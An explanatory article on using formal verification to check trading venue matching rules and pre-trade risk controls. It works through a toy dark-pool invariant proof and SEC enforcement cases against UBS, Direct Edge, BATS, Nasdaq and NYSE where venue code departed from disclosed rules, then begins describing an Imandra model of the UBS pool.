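# Formal verification of trading venue rules and financial risk checks

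## How trading venues match orders and what formal verification proves

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a system can and cannot do. Engineers describe the system and a requirement in exact terms, then prove that the requirement holds in every situation the description allows.

Stock markets are a natural place to try formal verification because they already run on fixed rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US securities markets, and its *Regulation of NMS Stock Alternative Trading Systems* (2018) contains the legal test for an exchange. The system must bring together the orders of multiple buyers and sellers and use "established, non-discretionary methods" by which those orders interact. So a program applies the rules, and nobody at the venue chooses who gets the shares. Anyone who knows the rules can in principle write them as mathematics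 and work out what they permit. The automatic checks that brokers run on outgoing orders are also fixed rules, and usually simpler.

### A small order book

The two basic instructions are the market order and the limit order. The SEC's investor bulletin *Understanding Order Types* defines a market order as an order to buy or sell at the best available price, with no guarantee of what that price will be. A limit order trades only at a stated price or better, and may not trade at all. Limit orders that cannot trade immediately wait in the venue's order book. The price on a waiting buy order is called a bid, and the price on a waiting sell order is called an offer.

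Here is a book for one stock on one exchange:

| Order | Side | Shares | Limit price | Arrived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Sell | 200 | $10.06 | 9:30:02 |
| B | Sell | 100 | $10.05 | 9:30:04 |
| C | Buy | 100 | $10.01 | 9:30:01 |
| D | Buy | 300 | $10.01 | 9:30:03 |
| E | Buy | 200 | $10.00 | 9:30:00 |

Under price-time priority, better prices trade first and, at equal prices, earlier orders trade first. The best bid is $10.01 and the best offer is $10.05. Suppose a market order to sell 250 shares arrives. It trades 100 shares with C, then 150 with D, who bid for 300. C goes before D because they bid the same price and C came first. E has waited longest but gets nothing because E bids a cent less.

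Now a limit order to buy 200 shares at $10.05 arrives. It takes B's 100 shares at $10.05. It cannot trade with A, who wants $10.06, so the unfilled part of the order, for 100 shares, stays in the book at $10.05 and becomes the new best bid.

The SEC's *In the Matter of EDGA Exchange, Inc., and EDGX Exchange, Inc* (2015), an enforcement order against two exchanges, describes the common refinements that real venues add. Many venues accept hidden orders, which can trade but do not appear in market data, and at any given price a displayed order goes ahead of a hidden one. If C were hidden in the book above, D would trade first. Each order also carries a time stamp, and an order that gets a new one, for example because its owner changed certain terms, loses its place to everything already waiting at that price. The rules for who gets a new time stamp, and when, can be worth a great deal of money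 to a firm that depends on being first in the queue.

The same stock trades on many venues at once. The national best bid and offer (NBBO) is the highest displayed bid and the lowest displayed offer across all of them. If a second exchange displays a bid of $10.03 and no venue displays an offer below $10.05, the NBBO is $10.03 and $10.05. *NMS security designation and definitions*, part of the online US code of regulations (eCFR), defines a bid or offer as a price for at least one "round lot", the standard trading unit.

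With a better bid on the second exchange, the market order to sell 250 shares could not simply trade at $10.01. The US trade-through rule requires venues to have procedures reasonably designed to prevent trades at prices worse than the best quotation that another venue displays and will fill automatically. Unless one of the rule's exceptions applied, the first exchange would have to route the order to the better bid or cancel it and return it to the broker.

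A pegged order's price moves with a reference price, such as the midpoint of the NBBO. If the best national bid is $10.03 and the best offer is $10.05, a buy order pegged to the midpoint is priced at $10.04. If the best bid then falls to $10.01, the order's price automatically drops to $10.03. Venues get the NBBO from data feeds, and according to the SEC, the operator of an alternative trading system chooses both the data source and the calculation method. Two venues can therefore briefly have different midpoints.

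### The check before the venue

Most traders reach a venue through a broker, which runs a pre-trade risk check on their orders before passing them on. The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires such controls. According to the SEC's FAQ on the rule, the financial controls must stop orders that would take a customer or the broker past a pre-set credit or capital threshold, orders whose price or size falls outside set bounds, and orders that look like accidental duplicates.

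For example, a customer with a $1,000,000 limit has already used $990,000 of it and sends an order to buy 2,000 shares at $10.05. This $20,100 order would bring the total to $1,010,100, so the check rejects it before it reaches the venue. In its *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, gives a version of this check as good practice. The version is a "hard" block that keeps a bond order from reaching a venue if it would breach a threshold.

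The position of the check matters because price-time priority does not protect against ruinous orders. A matching program ranks them by price and time stamp, like any other order.

### What venues must disclose

Much of how a registered US exchange operates is public. The SEC must approve its application before trading starts, and both the application and the approval are published. The exchange must then file proposed rules and rule changes for public comment and, in many cases, for approval. The rules must cover its order types, because traders use these to tell the exchange how to handle their orders. Describing order types only in technical manuals for members does not meet this requirement, as the SEC noted in the order against EDGA and EDGX.

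An alternative trading system (ATS) does the same job as an exchange under lighter regulation. It need not register as an exchange if its operator registers as a broker-dealer and complies with a set of conditions called Regulation ATS. "Dark pool" is the usual name for an ATS that does not publicly display its quotations, though the term has no legal definition. According to the SEC, 33 ATSs handled 11.4% of share volume in US exchange-listed stocks in the first quarter of 2018, and most of them operated as dark pools.

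Until the 2018 reform, the operator of an ATS described the system to the SEC on Form ATS. It filed the form at least 20 days before opening, and an amendment at least 20 days before any material change. The form covered how the system worked, how orders entered it and how they traded. The filing served only as notice, and the SEC did not approve it. The form was also "deemed confidential when filed", so a trader deciding whether to send orders to a dark pool could not look up its priority rules unless the operator published them. The Swiss bank UBS was subject to these disclosure rules when it ran the dark pool for which the SEC later fined it.

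Form ATS-N, which is public and far more specific, replaced the confidential filing for systems that trade exchange-listed stocks. The SEC's *Form ATS-N* requires the operator to explain, in the item on order types, each type's priority on entry and any later change to it, whether and when an order can receive a new time stamp, and any case in which an order could lose priority to a later arrival at the same price. For pegged orders, the operator must also explain how price and rank move with the NBBO and at what price the order can trade. A mathematical model of the venue would require much of the same information, but operators give it in ordinary prose. According to Owens, Newman and colleagues (2019), in *SEC Adopts Significant Changes to Reg ATS*, the SEC prescribed no format for the answers but suggested a table as one possibility. The SEC's *Form ATS-N Filings and Information* lists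 UBS's form, which the bank filed in February 2019 and which took effect that October.

A Form ATS-N can take effect without the SEC vouching for its accuracy. The cover of every form carries a notice that the SEC has not passed on the merits or accuracy of its contents, which Owens and colleagues explain as a way to avoid any impression that the SEC reviews the merits. The SEC does review the form and can declare it ineffective, but WilmerHale's client note *SEC Adopts Significant Changes to Regulation ATS* (2018) quotes the agency as confining that review to whether the disclosures are complete and comprehensible. The operator has a strong reason to be truthful, because it certifies that the form is current, true and complete, and deliberate misstatements can be criminal. However, this certification gives readers no independent evidence that the software behaves as described.

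### Proving one rule about a toy venue

A very simple dark pool might be required never to leave a buy order and a sell order waiting in its book at prices that would let them trade. For example, if one trader will pay $10.05 and another will accept $10.05, their orders should not both be waiting in the book.

The formal model is an exact description of the pool. Its state consists of two collections, the waiting buys and the waiting sells, each order having a price and a quantity. At the start both collections are empty. Only two kinds of step can change them:

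- An order arrives. If it is a buy with limit price *p*, the pool trades it against the lowest-priced waiting sell, then the next lowest, and so on, as long as the newcomer has shares left to buy and some waiting sell has a price of *p* or less. Any remainder joins the waiting buys at price *p*. Arriving sells work the same way in mirror image.
- An owner cancels a waiting order, and the pool removes it.

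The property is the requirement in exact form. For every waiting buy *b* and every waiting sell *s*,

price(*b*) < price(*s*).

This property is an invariant if it holds at the start and after every possible step. The book starts empty, so no pair of orders exists to break the property. Now suppose the property holds and a buy arrives at price *p*. Trading must eventually stop, because each round either uses up the buy or removes one waiting sell. If it stops because the buy has no shares left, nothing joins the book and some sells may have left it, so every remaining pair was there before and already satisfied the property. If it stops because no waiting sell has a price of *p* or less, the rest of the buy joins the book at *p*, and every waiting sell is above *p*. The same argument, with buys and sells swapped, covers an arriving sell. A cancellation only removes orders, so it cannot create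 a pair that breaks the property. The property therefore holds after any sequence of orders and cancellations.

If the pool also accepts orders pegged to the midpoint, the model needs a third kind of step, in which the NBBO changes and the pool recalculates the price of each pegged order. Adding this step makes the property false.

In one counterexample, the national quotes are $10.03 and $10.05, a pegged buy waits in the pool at $10.04, and a limit order to sell waits there at $10.05. The pool displays no orders, so the sell order doesn't affect the national quotes. Prices elsewhere then rise, the national quotes become $10.05 and $10.07, and the pegged buy moves to $10.06. The buyer will now pay $10.06 and the seller will accept $10.05, but the pool doesn't match them because it checks for trades only when an order arrives.

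One repair is for the pool to remove each pegged order from the book when the NBBO changes and add it back as a new arrival at its new price. Removing orders and adding an arrival both preserve the property, so the old proof covers the new step with almost no extra work. But a returning order presumably gets a new time stamp, which would send it to the back of the queue each time the NBBO changes, however long it has waited. An operator who wants to keep the old time stamps needs a different rule and another proof. Attempting the proof exposed a question of fairness, because the English rule "pegged orders reprice when the NBBO changes" doesn't specify whether a repriced order keeps its time stamp.

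Testing would have been less certain to find the fault. A test runs the program on one sequence of events and compares the result with the expected one. With 1,000 possible prices, 1,000 possible sizes and two sides, there are two million different orders and about 3 × 10³¹ sequences of five orders. Testing them all at a million tests a second would take around 10¹⁸ years. Testers instead choose a sensible sample, and someone who never thought of moving the NBBO while a sell order sat just above the midpoint would have missed the fault. Testing does have the large advantage of running the real program, including the parts that nobody thought to model.

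People rarely do long proofs of this kind by hand. A theorem prover, such as Coq or Isabelle, is software that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic, usually with a person guiding the argument. An automatic solver searches for values that make a given formula true. For the toy pool, an engineer could ask a solver for a book that satisfies the property and a single step that breaks it. If the solver finds them, it can return them as a candidate counterexample. If it establishes that none exist, and the property holds at the start, the property is an invariant. Some tools combine the two approaches. *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra* (Passmore, 2024) presents one that Passmore's own company built, in which the model is also a program that engineers can run.

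### Law, disclosed rules, model and code

A claim that somebody has "verified" a trading venue could be about the law, the venue's disclosed rules, a formal model, or the running code. A proof concerns the formal model, and it applies to the others only as far as someone has separately established that they correspond to the model.

A proof of the toy property does not establish compliance with Regulation NMS, the SEC's 2005 rules for the national market, even though "the book never crosses" could loosely describe both. The toy property concerns undisplayed orders inside one dark pool. The regulation directs exchanges to have rules under which members reasonably avoid displaying quotations that match or cross the protected quotations of other venues.

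The rules being modelled can also change. In November 2025, a new SEC definition of a round lot took effect, making its size depend on a stock's average price. A model that fixed the round lot at 100 shares would have become wrong for some stocks that month, even though every proof about it remained mathematically sound. In June 2026, the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) proposed a larger change, abolishing both the trade-through rule and the restriction on crossing quotations. *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported in October that proposed changes to Regulation NMS could come in early 2027.

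To build the model, a person has to translate the disclosed rules from English into mathematics, and where the disclosure is vague, that person has to choose an interpretation. The faulty toy pool and the repaired one are both fair readings of "pegged orders reprice when the NBBO changes", yet the property holds for only one of them. Disclosed rules can also be clear but unlawful. For instance, the law prohibits an exchange's rules from permitting unfair discrimination between customers, and a proof that a model follows the rulebook does not show that the rules meet this requirement.

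The code can differ from the model in ways unrelated to the rules. A programmer may round a midpoint to the nearest cent where the model keeps the half cent. The program may handle two simultaneous messages in a sequence that the model excludes. Even code that matches the model exactly relies on assumptions about its environment, such as the accuracy of the NBBO it receives. If the data feed is late, the toy pool will match its pegged orders at an outdated midpoint, even though it follows the model correctly.

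Passmore asks venue operators whether the documentation of their order types matches the implementation, and he divides the work of checking into separate steps. Engineers first build a model tied to the venue's regulatory filings and prove properties of it. They then generate tests from the model and run them on the real system, and afterwards they audit its trading for departures from the verified design. Passmore's company sells tools for this work, so his case for its urgency deserves some caution, but the steps are separate whichever tools engineers use. For a dark pool, someone has to check whether the form on the SEC's website agrees with the program that matches the orders.

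## Cases in which venues ran code that differed from their disclosed rules

SEC examiners found that the UBS dark pool accepted orders that UBS had told the SEC it would reject. Subscribers could not compare the pool's behavior with the bank's filing, because such filings were confidential before the 2018 reform. The SEC has brought similar cases against the Direct Edge exchanges, Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), and the exchange operator BATS reported a fault of its own. These cases are good evidence of what a verifier must catch, but UBS, Direct Edge, Nasdaq and NYSE all settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court has tested the facts.

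### Fractions of a cent at UBS

Rule 612 of Regulation NMS bars venues from accepting or ranking orders priced in fractions of a cent, unless the price is below a dollar. It is meant to stop traders from stepping ahead of others by trivial amounts. UBS wrote in its Form ATS that its pool would accept only orders priced in "penny increments" and would screen for any others. The SEC (2015) found in its order against the bank that the pool had accepted and ranked hundreds of millions of sub-penny orders between May 2008 and March 2011. These orders came from four sources, two of which UBS had built on purpose.

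One was an order type called PrimaryPegPlus, which UBS offered from June 2010 to March 2011. It let a subscriber peg an order to the national best bid or offer, plus or minus a chosen percentage of the spread, which is the gap between the two. A buy order pegged *k* percent of the spread above the bid has the price

bid + (*k*/100) × (offer − bid).

UBS's user manual gave an example with national quotes of $50.00 and $50.02. A buy order at the bid plus 10% of the spread would be priced at $50.00 + 0.10 × $0.02 = $50.002. Because the pool used price-time priority, this order would trade before every buy order at $50.00, even those entered earlier. On 100 shares, this priority would cost the buyer 20 cents, while the smallest lawful improvement, one cent a share, would cost a dollar. At launch, the minimum improvement was 1% of the spread, which in this example gives a price of $50.0002 and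 a cost of two cents. UBS thought that was too little and raised the minimum to 10% in August 2010, after which one high-frequency trading firm stopped using the order type.

A proof of price-time priority would not have exposed this fault, because the pool ranked $50.002 ahead of $50.00, as the priority rule requires. The program violated a different requirement, that every price be a whole number of cents. With *k* = 10, the formula gives a whole number of cents only when the spread is a multiple of ten cents, so a solver would produce a counterexample almost immediately. (Passmore's company later built a formal model of the UBS venue.) Anyone who read the manual could also have found a counterexample, but UBS did not attach the manual to its form, and until December 2011 it told the SEC that the pool had no manual.

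The other designed source, Whole Penny Offset, is harder to spot. From 2008 to June 2010, subscribers could place an order at the best bid, the best offer or the midpoint, plus or minus exactly one cent. With national quotes of $30.00 and $30.02, the midpoint is $30.01 and the two offset prices are $30.00 and $30.02, both lawful. If the offer rises to $30.03, the midpoint becomes $30.015 and the offset prices become $30.005 and $30.025, both unlawful. So a lawful order could become unlawful after it arrived because a quote changed on another venue. A tester who tried only spreads of two or four cents would have seen nothing wrong. Whole Penny Offset orders led to trades in about 1.5 million shares between January 2009 and June 2010.

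The remaining sub-penny orders were unintentional, and most came from a coding error in UBS's smart order router, the program that chooses a venue for each order. To trade at the midpoint, the router should have sent a pegged order, which may lawfully have a half-cent price. Instead it calculated the midpoint and sent a limit order at that price, which is unlawful whenever the price includes half a cent. UBS discovered the error in May 2010 and fixed it within a few weeks.

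The fourth source was PTSS, the bank's platform for algorithmic trading, and in this case staff knew about the sub-penny orders. In March 2010 an automated report showed that UBS had sent over a thousand of them from PTSS to other venues in one day. A compliance officer blamed bad market data and asked for a control to prevent the problem. Another employee, noting that a replacement platform was due in two months, proposed to "make no change to PTSS". In mid-July UBS sent more than 17,000 such orders in a single day. In August the compliance officer was still asking for "a hard cut-off date", and PTSS kept producing the orders until at least September.

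The pool ranked orders from all four sources at prices that it should have refused. The invariant that covers all four is that every order in the book has a whole-cent price, unless it is pegged to the midpoint or the stock trades below a dollar. A PrimaryPegPlus order arrives with a percentage and no price, so a filter on the price field of incoming messages would have stopped the faulty orders from the router and PTSS, but not those from UBS's own two order types. The program has to check the price that the pool calculates, and check it again each time the NBBO moves.

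### The restriction that UBS did not disclose

From March 2010, UBS protected the orders of clients who paid to use its trading algorithms from trading with firms it had classed as "non-natural". These were largely or entirely high-frequency traders and market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell). UBS first classed firms by subjective criteria, and later by how market prices moved in the second after a firm's trades. It called this feature the natural-only crossing restriction. Other subscribers could not use it, and many did not know it existed.

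Meanwhile, according to the manual, priority was "based on price first and receipt time second". Suppose a market maker bids $20.01 in the pool and a pension fund bids $20.00, and an algorithm's order to sell at $20.00 or better arrives with the restriction switched on. Under the manual's rule the order would trade with the market maker, but the restriction makes it skip that bid and trade with the pension fund. If the pension fund were absent, the sell order could wait in the book alongside a bid high enough to fill it, which the toy pool's proof ruled out. Even with no mistake in the proof, someone who modelled the UBS pool from its manual would have proved a property that the real pool lacked.

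In September 2010 a UBS employee suggested telling a firm that UBS had labelled it non-natural, but a colleague refused because it "raises too many questions". UBS added the restriction to the manual in November 2011 but did not send that version to all subscribers until July 2012. It had also pitched the PrimaryPegPlus order type almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency firms. About eight of the roughly 35 firms that subscribed to the pool at launch never received notice of the order type.

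UBS withdrew PrimaryPegPlus in March 2011, after an SEC examination team found it and questioned its legality. When the SEC (2015) announced the settlement, it attributed the disclosure findings to that examination and a later investigation. UBS paid more than $14.4 million in repaid gains, interest and a $12 million penalty, which was then the SEC's largest against an alternative trading system.

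The SEC also found that UBS had not kept proper order records. For at least August to November 2010, the missing data included whether each order had used the natural-only restriction. An auditor replaying the orders from those months would have seen the pool skip some of them and could not have determined why from the data.

### Three kinds of price sliding at Direct Edge

Direct Edge ran two exchanges, EDGA and EDGX. Regulation NMS restricted both from displaying a bid that would "lock" the market by matching another venue's offer, or "cross" it by exceeding that offer. If the best national bid is $7.99 and the best offer is $8.00, a new bid at $8.00 would lock the market. If the customer does not want the order routed elsewhere, the exchange can use price sliding, which displays the bid at $7.99 until it can be shown at $8.00 without locking or crossing the market.

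The rulebooks of both exchanges described one price-sliding process and called it the default, but the exchanges offered three: Price Adjust, Single Re-Price and Hide Not Slide. The SEC found that the mismatch lasted from July 2010, when both began operating as registered exchanges, until late 2014.

Suppose bid X arrives at 10:00:00 with a limit of $8.00, and a Hide Not Slide bid Y arrives a second later with the same limit. At 10:00:05 the $8.00 offers on other venues disappear, the best national offer becomes $8.01, and both bids can be displayed at $8.00. The outcome on EDGA is as follows.

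| | X under the written rule | X under Price Adjust | Y under Hide Not Slide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price displayed before 10:00:05 | $7.99 | $7.99 | $7.99 |
| Highest price at which it can trade before 10:00:05 | $8.00 | $7.99 | $8.00 |
| Time stamp after 10:00:05 | 10:00:05 | 10:00:05 | 10:00:01 |

If someone now offers to sell at $8.00, Y trades first, although X arrived earlier and slid as the rulebook described. This is because X received a new time stamp when it was displayed at $8.00, while Y kept its old one. If X is a Price Adjust order, it is behind Y even before 10:00:05, because until then it can pay only $7.99. A Single Re-Price order would have stayed at $7.99 permanently.

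The written rule gives the ranking of a bid that would cross an offer, but not of one that would only lock it, such as X, so a reader has to infer that X ranks at $8.00. The table does not show this gap.

Hide Not Slide had further exceptions. On EDGA, Y would have received a new time stamp if an intermarket sweep order, which a trader sends together with orders to other venues, had made the $8.00 bid possible. EDGX instead ranked Y at the midpoint, $7.995, with discretion to pay up to $8.00. When it displayed Y at $8.00, it gave the bid a new time stamp but placed it ahead of almost every other order at that price, including bids that had slid earlier. A model that ranks orders by price and then time stamp would not reproduce the queue on EDGX.

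Direct Edge created Hide Not Slide after a high-frequency trading firm complained of losing its place in the queue. The firm suggested that it would probably send 12 to 15 million orders a day if it got such an order type, up from 4 or 5 million. Direct Edge gave this firm and some others complete details of how the order type worked, but never put them in a document for all members. Both exchanges opened with Hide Not Slide as the default and switched to Price Adjust in October 2010, and EDGA switched back a month later. Before the October change, Direct Edge reminded the high-frequency firms to mark their orders explicitly, an option that the rulebook did not disclose.

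For a short time EDGX also broke price-time priority outright. Suppose a sell order at $8.00 was waiting on EDGX when a Hide Not Slide bid at $8.00 arrived marked "post only", an instruction not to trade with orders already in the book. Traders use this instruction to earn the rebate that many exchanges pay for waiting orders. EDGX would add the bid to its book, leaving a buyer and a seller waiting at the same price. If a second sell order at $8.00 then arrived, it would trade with the bid immediately, ahead of the earlier seller. An attempt to prove the toy pool's invariant for EDGX would have failed at the step where the post-only bid joins the book. Members complained, and Direct Edge changed the program on September 2, 2010, without filing a rule change.

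The two exchanges paid $14 million, which the SEC (2015) described as its largest penalty against a national securities exchange. An SEC investigation established the facts, but Direct Edge had been sending the SEC's staff draft rule changes on price sliding since July 2011. Anyone could also have found part of the discrepancy by comparing the exchanges' public technical specifications, which listed all three processes by name, with their rulebooks, which had only one. That comparison would not have revealed how EDGX actually ranked Hide Not Slide orders, because the specifications gave the ranking price as the full $8.00 and the program used the midpoint.

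### BATS and the moving NBBO

BATS, then the third-largest US stock exchange operator, found its fault in a routine audit of its data. According to the notice it posted on its website in January 2013, quoted in WatersTechnology's *BATS Admits Price Execution Error*, the matching engine made two kinds of error "upon an NBBO update". In certain cases it allowed a trade-through (a trade at an inferior price). In others it let a short sale (a sale of borrowed shares) trade at or below the best national bid while a regulation restricted such sales. The Trade's *BATS looks to compensate after long-term system error* dates the errors from October 24, 2008 to January 4, 2013, and reports that undisplayed pegged orders were among those that may have traded at inferior prices. The toy pool failed at the same kind of step, when the NBBO moved while a pegged order was waiting.

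BATS first counted more than 440,000 affected trades, at a cost to customers of about $420,000. Two weeks later a spokesman cut this to around 12,000 trades and $17,000. McCrank (2013) reported the new figures in *BATS glitch affected far fewer trades than originally thought*, on the day BATS installed a fix. BATS had trouble identifying the affected trades even after it found the fault.

The revised figure also helps to explain why nobody noticed for four years. BATS handled 12.1 billion trades in that time, so roughly one in a million was wrong, by an average of about $1.40. A random sample of 100,000 trades would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of including an error. In remarks collected by IEEE Spectrum's *IT Hiccups of the Week*, the chief executive, Joe Ratterman, noted that no customer had complained. Ratterman blamed the layering of one regulation on another. Rules do interact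 in ways that are hard to foresee, but a change in the NBBO is among the most ordinary events a matching engine handles, and a model would have had to include it.

The SEC's enforcement division was looking into the BATS glitch in January 2013, according to a source quoted in *BATS glitch is latest to highlight the complexity of the markets* (McCrank, 2013). The reports from that month mention no penalty.

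### Nasdaq's Facebook auction

Nasdaq's failure in the auction that opened trading in Facebook's shares on May 18, 2012 was public within minutes. Such an auction gathers buy and sell orders and matches them all at one price. The SEC (2013) traced the trouble to a design limitation in the auction program, which fell 19 minutes behind the incoming orders. When the auction took place at about 11:30, it used only the orders and cancellations that had arrived by 11:11. It left out more than 38,000 orders that should have been included, and about 30,000 of those stayed stuck in the system for over two hours. According to InvestmentNews' *Nasdaq to pay $10 million to settle SEC Facebook case*, Nasdaq's chief executive had acknowledged "poor design" in software that put the auction into a loop.

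An invariant is of limited use against an infinite loop, because a program can loop forever without entering a forbidden state. Nasdaq needed a proof that the auction always finishes. The toy pool's proof included a small argument of this type, showing why each burst of trading must stop. A designer trying to write the same argument for an auction that keeps receiving orders and cancellations would have had to ask what stops the calculation from starting again.

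On a conference call, Nasdaq's managers then decided to go ahead with trading. They believed they had solved the problem by removing a few lines of code, although they did not understand its cause. Just before the auction, officials saw that its totals did not match those on Nasdaq's internal systems, but they did not act. Later, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel, managers asked engineers to modify calculations in the systems that prevent trade-throughs and improper short sales, and because of a miscommunication the engineers shut both systems down. Verifying Nasdaq's software the week before would not have covered these changes.

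The SEC found that Nasdaq had broken several of its own rules, including price-time priority, which it also broke for 365 orders in Zynga shares. The $10 million penalty was the largest against an exchange at the time.

### The New York Stock Exchange, 2008 to 2023

The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2014) covers failings at NYSE and its affiliates, several of them unrelated to matching. In four episodes, systems at NYSE or its sister exchange Arca clearly behaved differently from what the exchange's rules described.

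| Disclosed rule | What the system did | Dates | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NYSE's facility for large block trades can see hidden orders in the main book | It ran without the data feed of hidden orders, so some orders failed to trade | January 29 to April 3, 2009 | NYSE's partner in the venture noticed on February 3 |
| NYSE's floor brokers receive a feed of imbalances in orders for the closing auction from 3:40 p.m. | They received it from 2:00 p.m. | December 2008 to May 17, 2010 | NYSE's operations staff noticed soon after it began |
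| Arca's midpoint orders trade when the best bid equals the best offer | They waited until the two prices separated | March 29 to May 21, 2010 | An Arca employee noticed on April 7 |
| Arca's midpoint orders in stocks at $1 or more have whole-cent limit prices | Arca accepted limits in fractions of a cent | January 2, 2009 to October 18, 2010 | A customer contacted Arca |

The block-trading mismatch arose because nobody told the lawyers in New York, who filed the rule in November 2008, that the hidden-order feed might not be ready. Programmers in Chicago had known this by July. In the case of Arca's midpoint orders, the exchange changed the program before it filed the rule change.

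Arca's acceptance of illegal sub-penny limits shows the risk of relying on a system's design without checking its behavior. In October 2009, SEC examiners recommended that Arca periodically check whether its system rejected orders in illegal increments. Arca replied that it had designed the system to enforce the requirement and that its quality assurance was effective. By then the system had been accepting illegal limits for most of a year, and it continued to do so for another eleven months.

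The early feed to floor brokers began as an accidental side effect of a change NYSE made for its operations staff. SEC staff told NYSE in October 2009 and again in March 2010 that the feed broke the rule, but NYSE kept it running until May 2010. The SEC (2014) announced a $4.5 million penalty for all of the failings and required the exchanges to hire an independent consultant. Four years later, the SEC found further episodes in which NYSE exchanges operated without required rules or against the rules in force. Steven Peikin of the SEC called NYSE's violation of the earlier order a significant factor in the new penalties.

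A more recent case began with a maintenance job. NYSE's Rule 7.34 requires trading in every NYSE-listed stock to open with an auction. On January 24, 2023 the exchange skipped the auction for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed stocks and went straight to continuous trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) reconstructs the chain of events:

1. On the previous evening, NYSE staff started the backup trading system for maintenance. Afterwards they sent the shutdown commands to the primary system by mistake. It was already off, and the backup stayed on.
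2. An automated check of the backup failed. Staff attributed this to the unfinished maintenance and marked the failure as resolved.
3. During the night the backup sent out quotes with a price of zero and a size of zero for the 2,824 stocks. The central processor that combines US quotations published them, and NYSE's own market data system received them back and flagged those stocks as already quoted that day.
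4. Staff noticed that both systems were running, shut down the backup and restarted the primary. The restart cleared the flags from the primary system, but the market data system still had them and supplied them again.
5. At 9:30 the primary system checked whether each stock had already had its auction. It did so by looking for an NYSE quote from that day. It found one for each of the 2,824 stocks and skipped their auctions.

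Trading paused in 84 stocks almost at once because their opening prices were so far from the wider market. At 9:48 NYSE announced all its systems were operational. Its staff were monitoring whether each stock was open, not whether its auction had taken place, and they learned of the missing auctions only at about 10:09, while investigating the pauses. More than 4,000 trades were later undone. NYSE paid member firms over $5.77 million for their losses and paid a $9 million penalty to the SEC.

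The program inferred that any stock with an NYSE quote that day had already had its auction. A verifier could have stated this as an environment assumption and used it to prove that no stock trades before its auction. That result would have held every morning except this one. Without the assumption, the proof fails, and the counterexample is a quote that did not come from an auction. NYSE has since reprogrammed the system to keep its own record of auctions, so the inference is no longer needed, and NYSE now monitors whether the auctions have run.

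### Sorting the cases by cause

| Cause | Cases | What could have exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undisclosed feature | UBS's natural-only restriction, PrimaryPegPlus and Whole Penny Offset | Honest disclosure, or an audit by someone with full order data |
| Incomplete or inaccurate rule | Direct Edge's price sliding, NYSE's block facility, Arca's midpoint orders when bid equals offer | An attempt to model the rule, then a conformance check |
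| Coding or design error | UBS's router, EDGX's post-only bids, BATS, Nasdaq's auction, Arca's sub-penny limits, NYSE's skipped auctions | A proof if the design was wrong, a conformance check if only the code was |
| Known fault left unrepaired | UBS's PTSS platform, NYSE's early feed to floor brokers | Nothing further, since staff already knew |

Whole Penny Offset does not fit neatly in its row. The SEC did not accuse UBS of hiding the offset from subscribers, but the offset produced prices that UBS's filing ruled out.

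A proof is weakest against undisclosed features because the verifier models what the venue has disclosed. The natural-only restriction would have been missing from the model and from any tests generated from it. An audit of real trades could have revealed it, because the pool passed over better-priced orders, but the auditor would have needed everyone's confidential orders, so in practice only the bank or its regulator could have done it. The restriction was not an error in the matching program, and UBS could have fixed most of what was wrong with it by telling its subscribers. By contrast, a proof would have exposed PrimaryPegPlus's illegal prices once somebody included the order type in a model.

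When a rule is incomplete, much of the benefit comes from writing the formal model, before anything is proved. To model Direct Edge's rule, an engineer has to specify the rank and time stamp of a bid that locks the market, which the rulebook leaves partly open. A conformance check would then have shown that EDGA and EDGX departed from any reasonable reading of the rule. The SEC came close to demanding such a specification when it reserved the right, in the settlement, to order a review of whether the rulebooks described each order type's priority "in the full range of potential order book and execution scenarios". Formal models are designed to cover that range, which is hard to do in English prose. Where the rule and the program changed at different times, as at Arca, rerunning the conformance tests before each software release would have been enough.

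The coding and design errors are the strongest argument for formal methods. Several of them depended on a coincidence that a tester could easily miss, such as a quote changing at the wrong moment or a post-only bid meeting a sell order at the same price. A solver searches for such coincidences systematically. But the UBS router's design, which was to peg the order to the midpoint, was sound, and a proof about it would not have revealed that the code did something else. The SEC orders and press reports rarely give enough detail to tell whether a fault was in the design or only in the code, so a venue would need to check both.

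In the PTSS case, an automated report was already counting the illegal orders and a compliance officer was complaining about them, so better detection would not have helped, but prevention might have. If UBS had proved that its pool rejected every illegal sub-penny price, whatever program sent it, and had checked that the running code did the same, the faulty orders could not have entered the pool while the staff waited for the replacement.

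## Writing a venue's rules as a formal model

In 2015, after the SEC fined UBS, the London start-up Aesthetic Integration wrote a formal model of the bank's dark pool. *Case Study*, by the company's founders, Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), describes the model and four properties they wanted to prove about it.

The paper comes from a start-up that was selling Imandra, the tool that runs the model, and has since renamed itself after it. The founders also submitted the paper to UBS's innovation competition. They took the pool's rules from UBS's Form ATS of June 1, 2015, which was public although the law then treated such forms as confidential. They did not consult UBS and knew nothing about its code. The case study is therefore useful for seeing how a filing becomes a model, but it is weak evidence about the pool itself.

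The complete model has about 800 lines of code. Ignatovich and Passmore estimate that a person who knew the venue's actual specification could write it in two weeks at most. This forecast presumably assumes that the person would start from the generic venue model that comes with the tool, which already maintains books, matches orders and reports trades. Such a person would also know what the venue does where the form is vague. Ignatovich and Passmore did not, and most of their difficulties came from that.

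### Order types and effective prices

The modelling language is a cut-down version of OCaml, an ordinary programming language. *The Imandra Automated Reasoning System* (Passmore, Cruanes and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a "pure" subset in which every function terminates. The result of a pure function depends only on its inputs. Requiring functions to terminate rules out the kind of endless calculation that stalled Nasdaq's Facebook auction.

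The work starts with a list of order types, which takes one line of the model. UBS's form offers market, limit and pegged orders, along with limit and pegged "conditional indications". With a conditional indication, a trader signals possible interest in a trade without committing to it. When the pool finds a possible match, it invites the trader to send a firm order.

Next, the modeller defines each type's effective price, which is the price at which the order is willing to trade at that moment. For a buy order, the definitions are:

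- **Market order:** the national best offer.
- **Limit order:** the limit price or the national best offer, whichever is lower.
- **Pegged order:** the reference price or the order's own limit, whichever is lower. The reference price is the best bid, the midpoint or the best offer, as the trader chooses.
- **Conditional indication:** the same as for the matching type of firm order.

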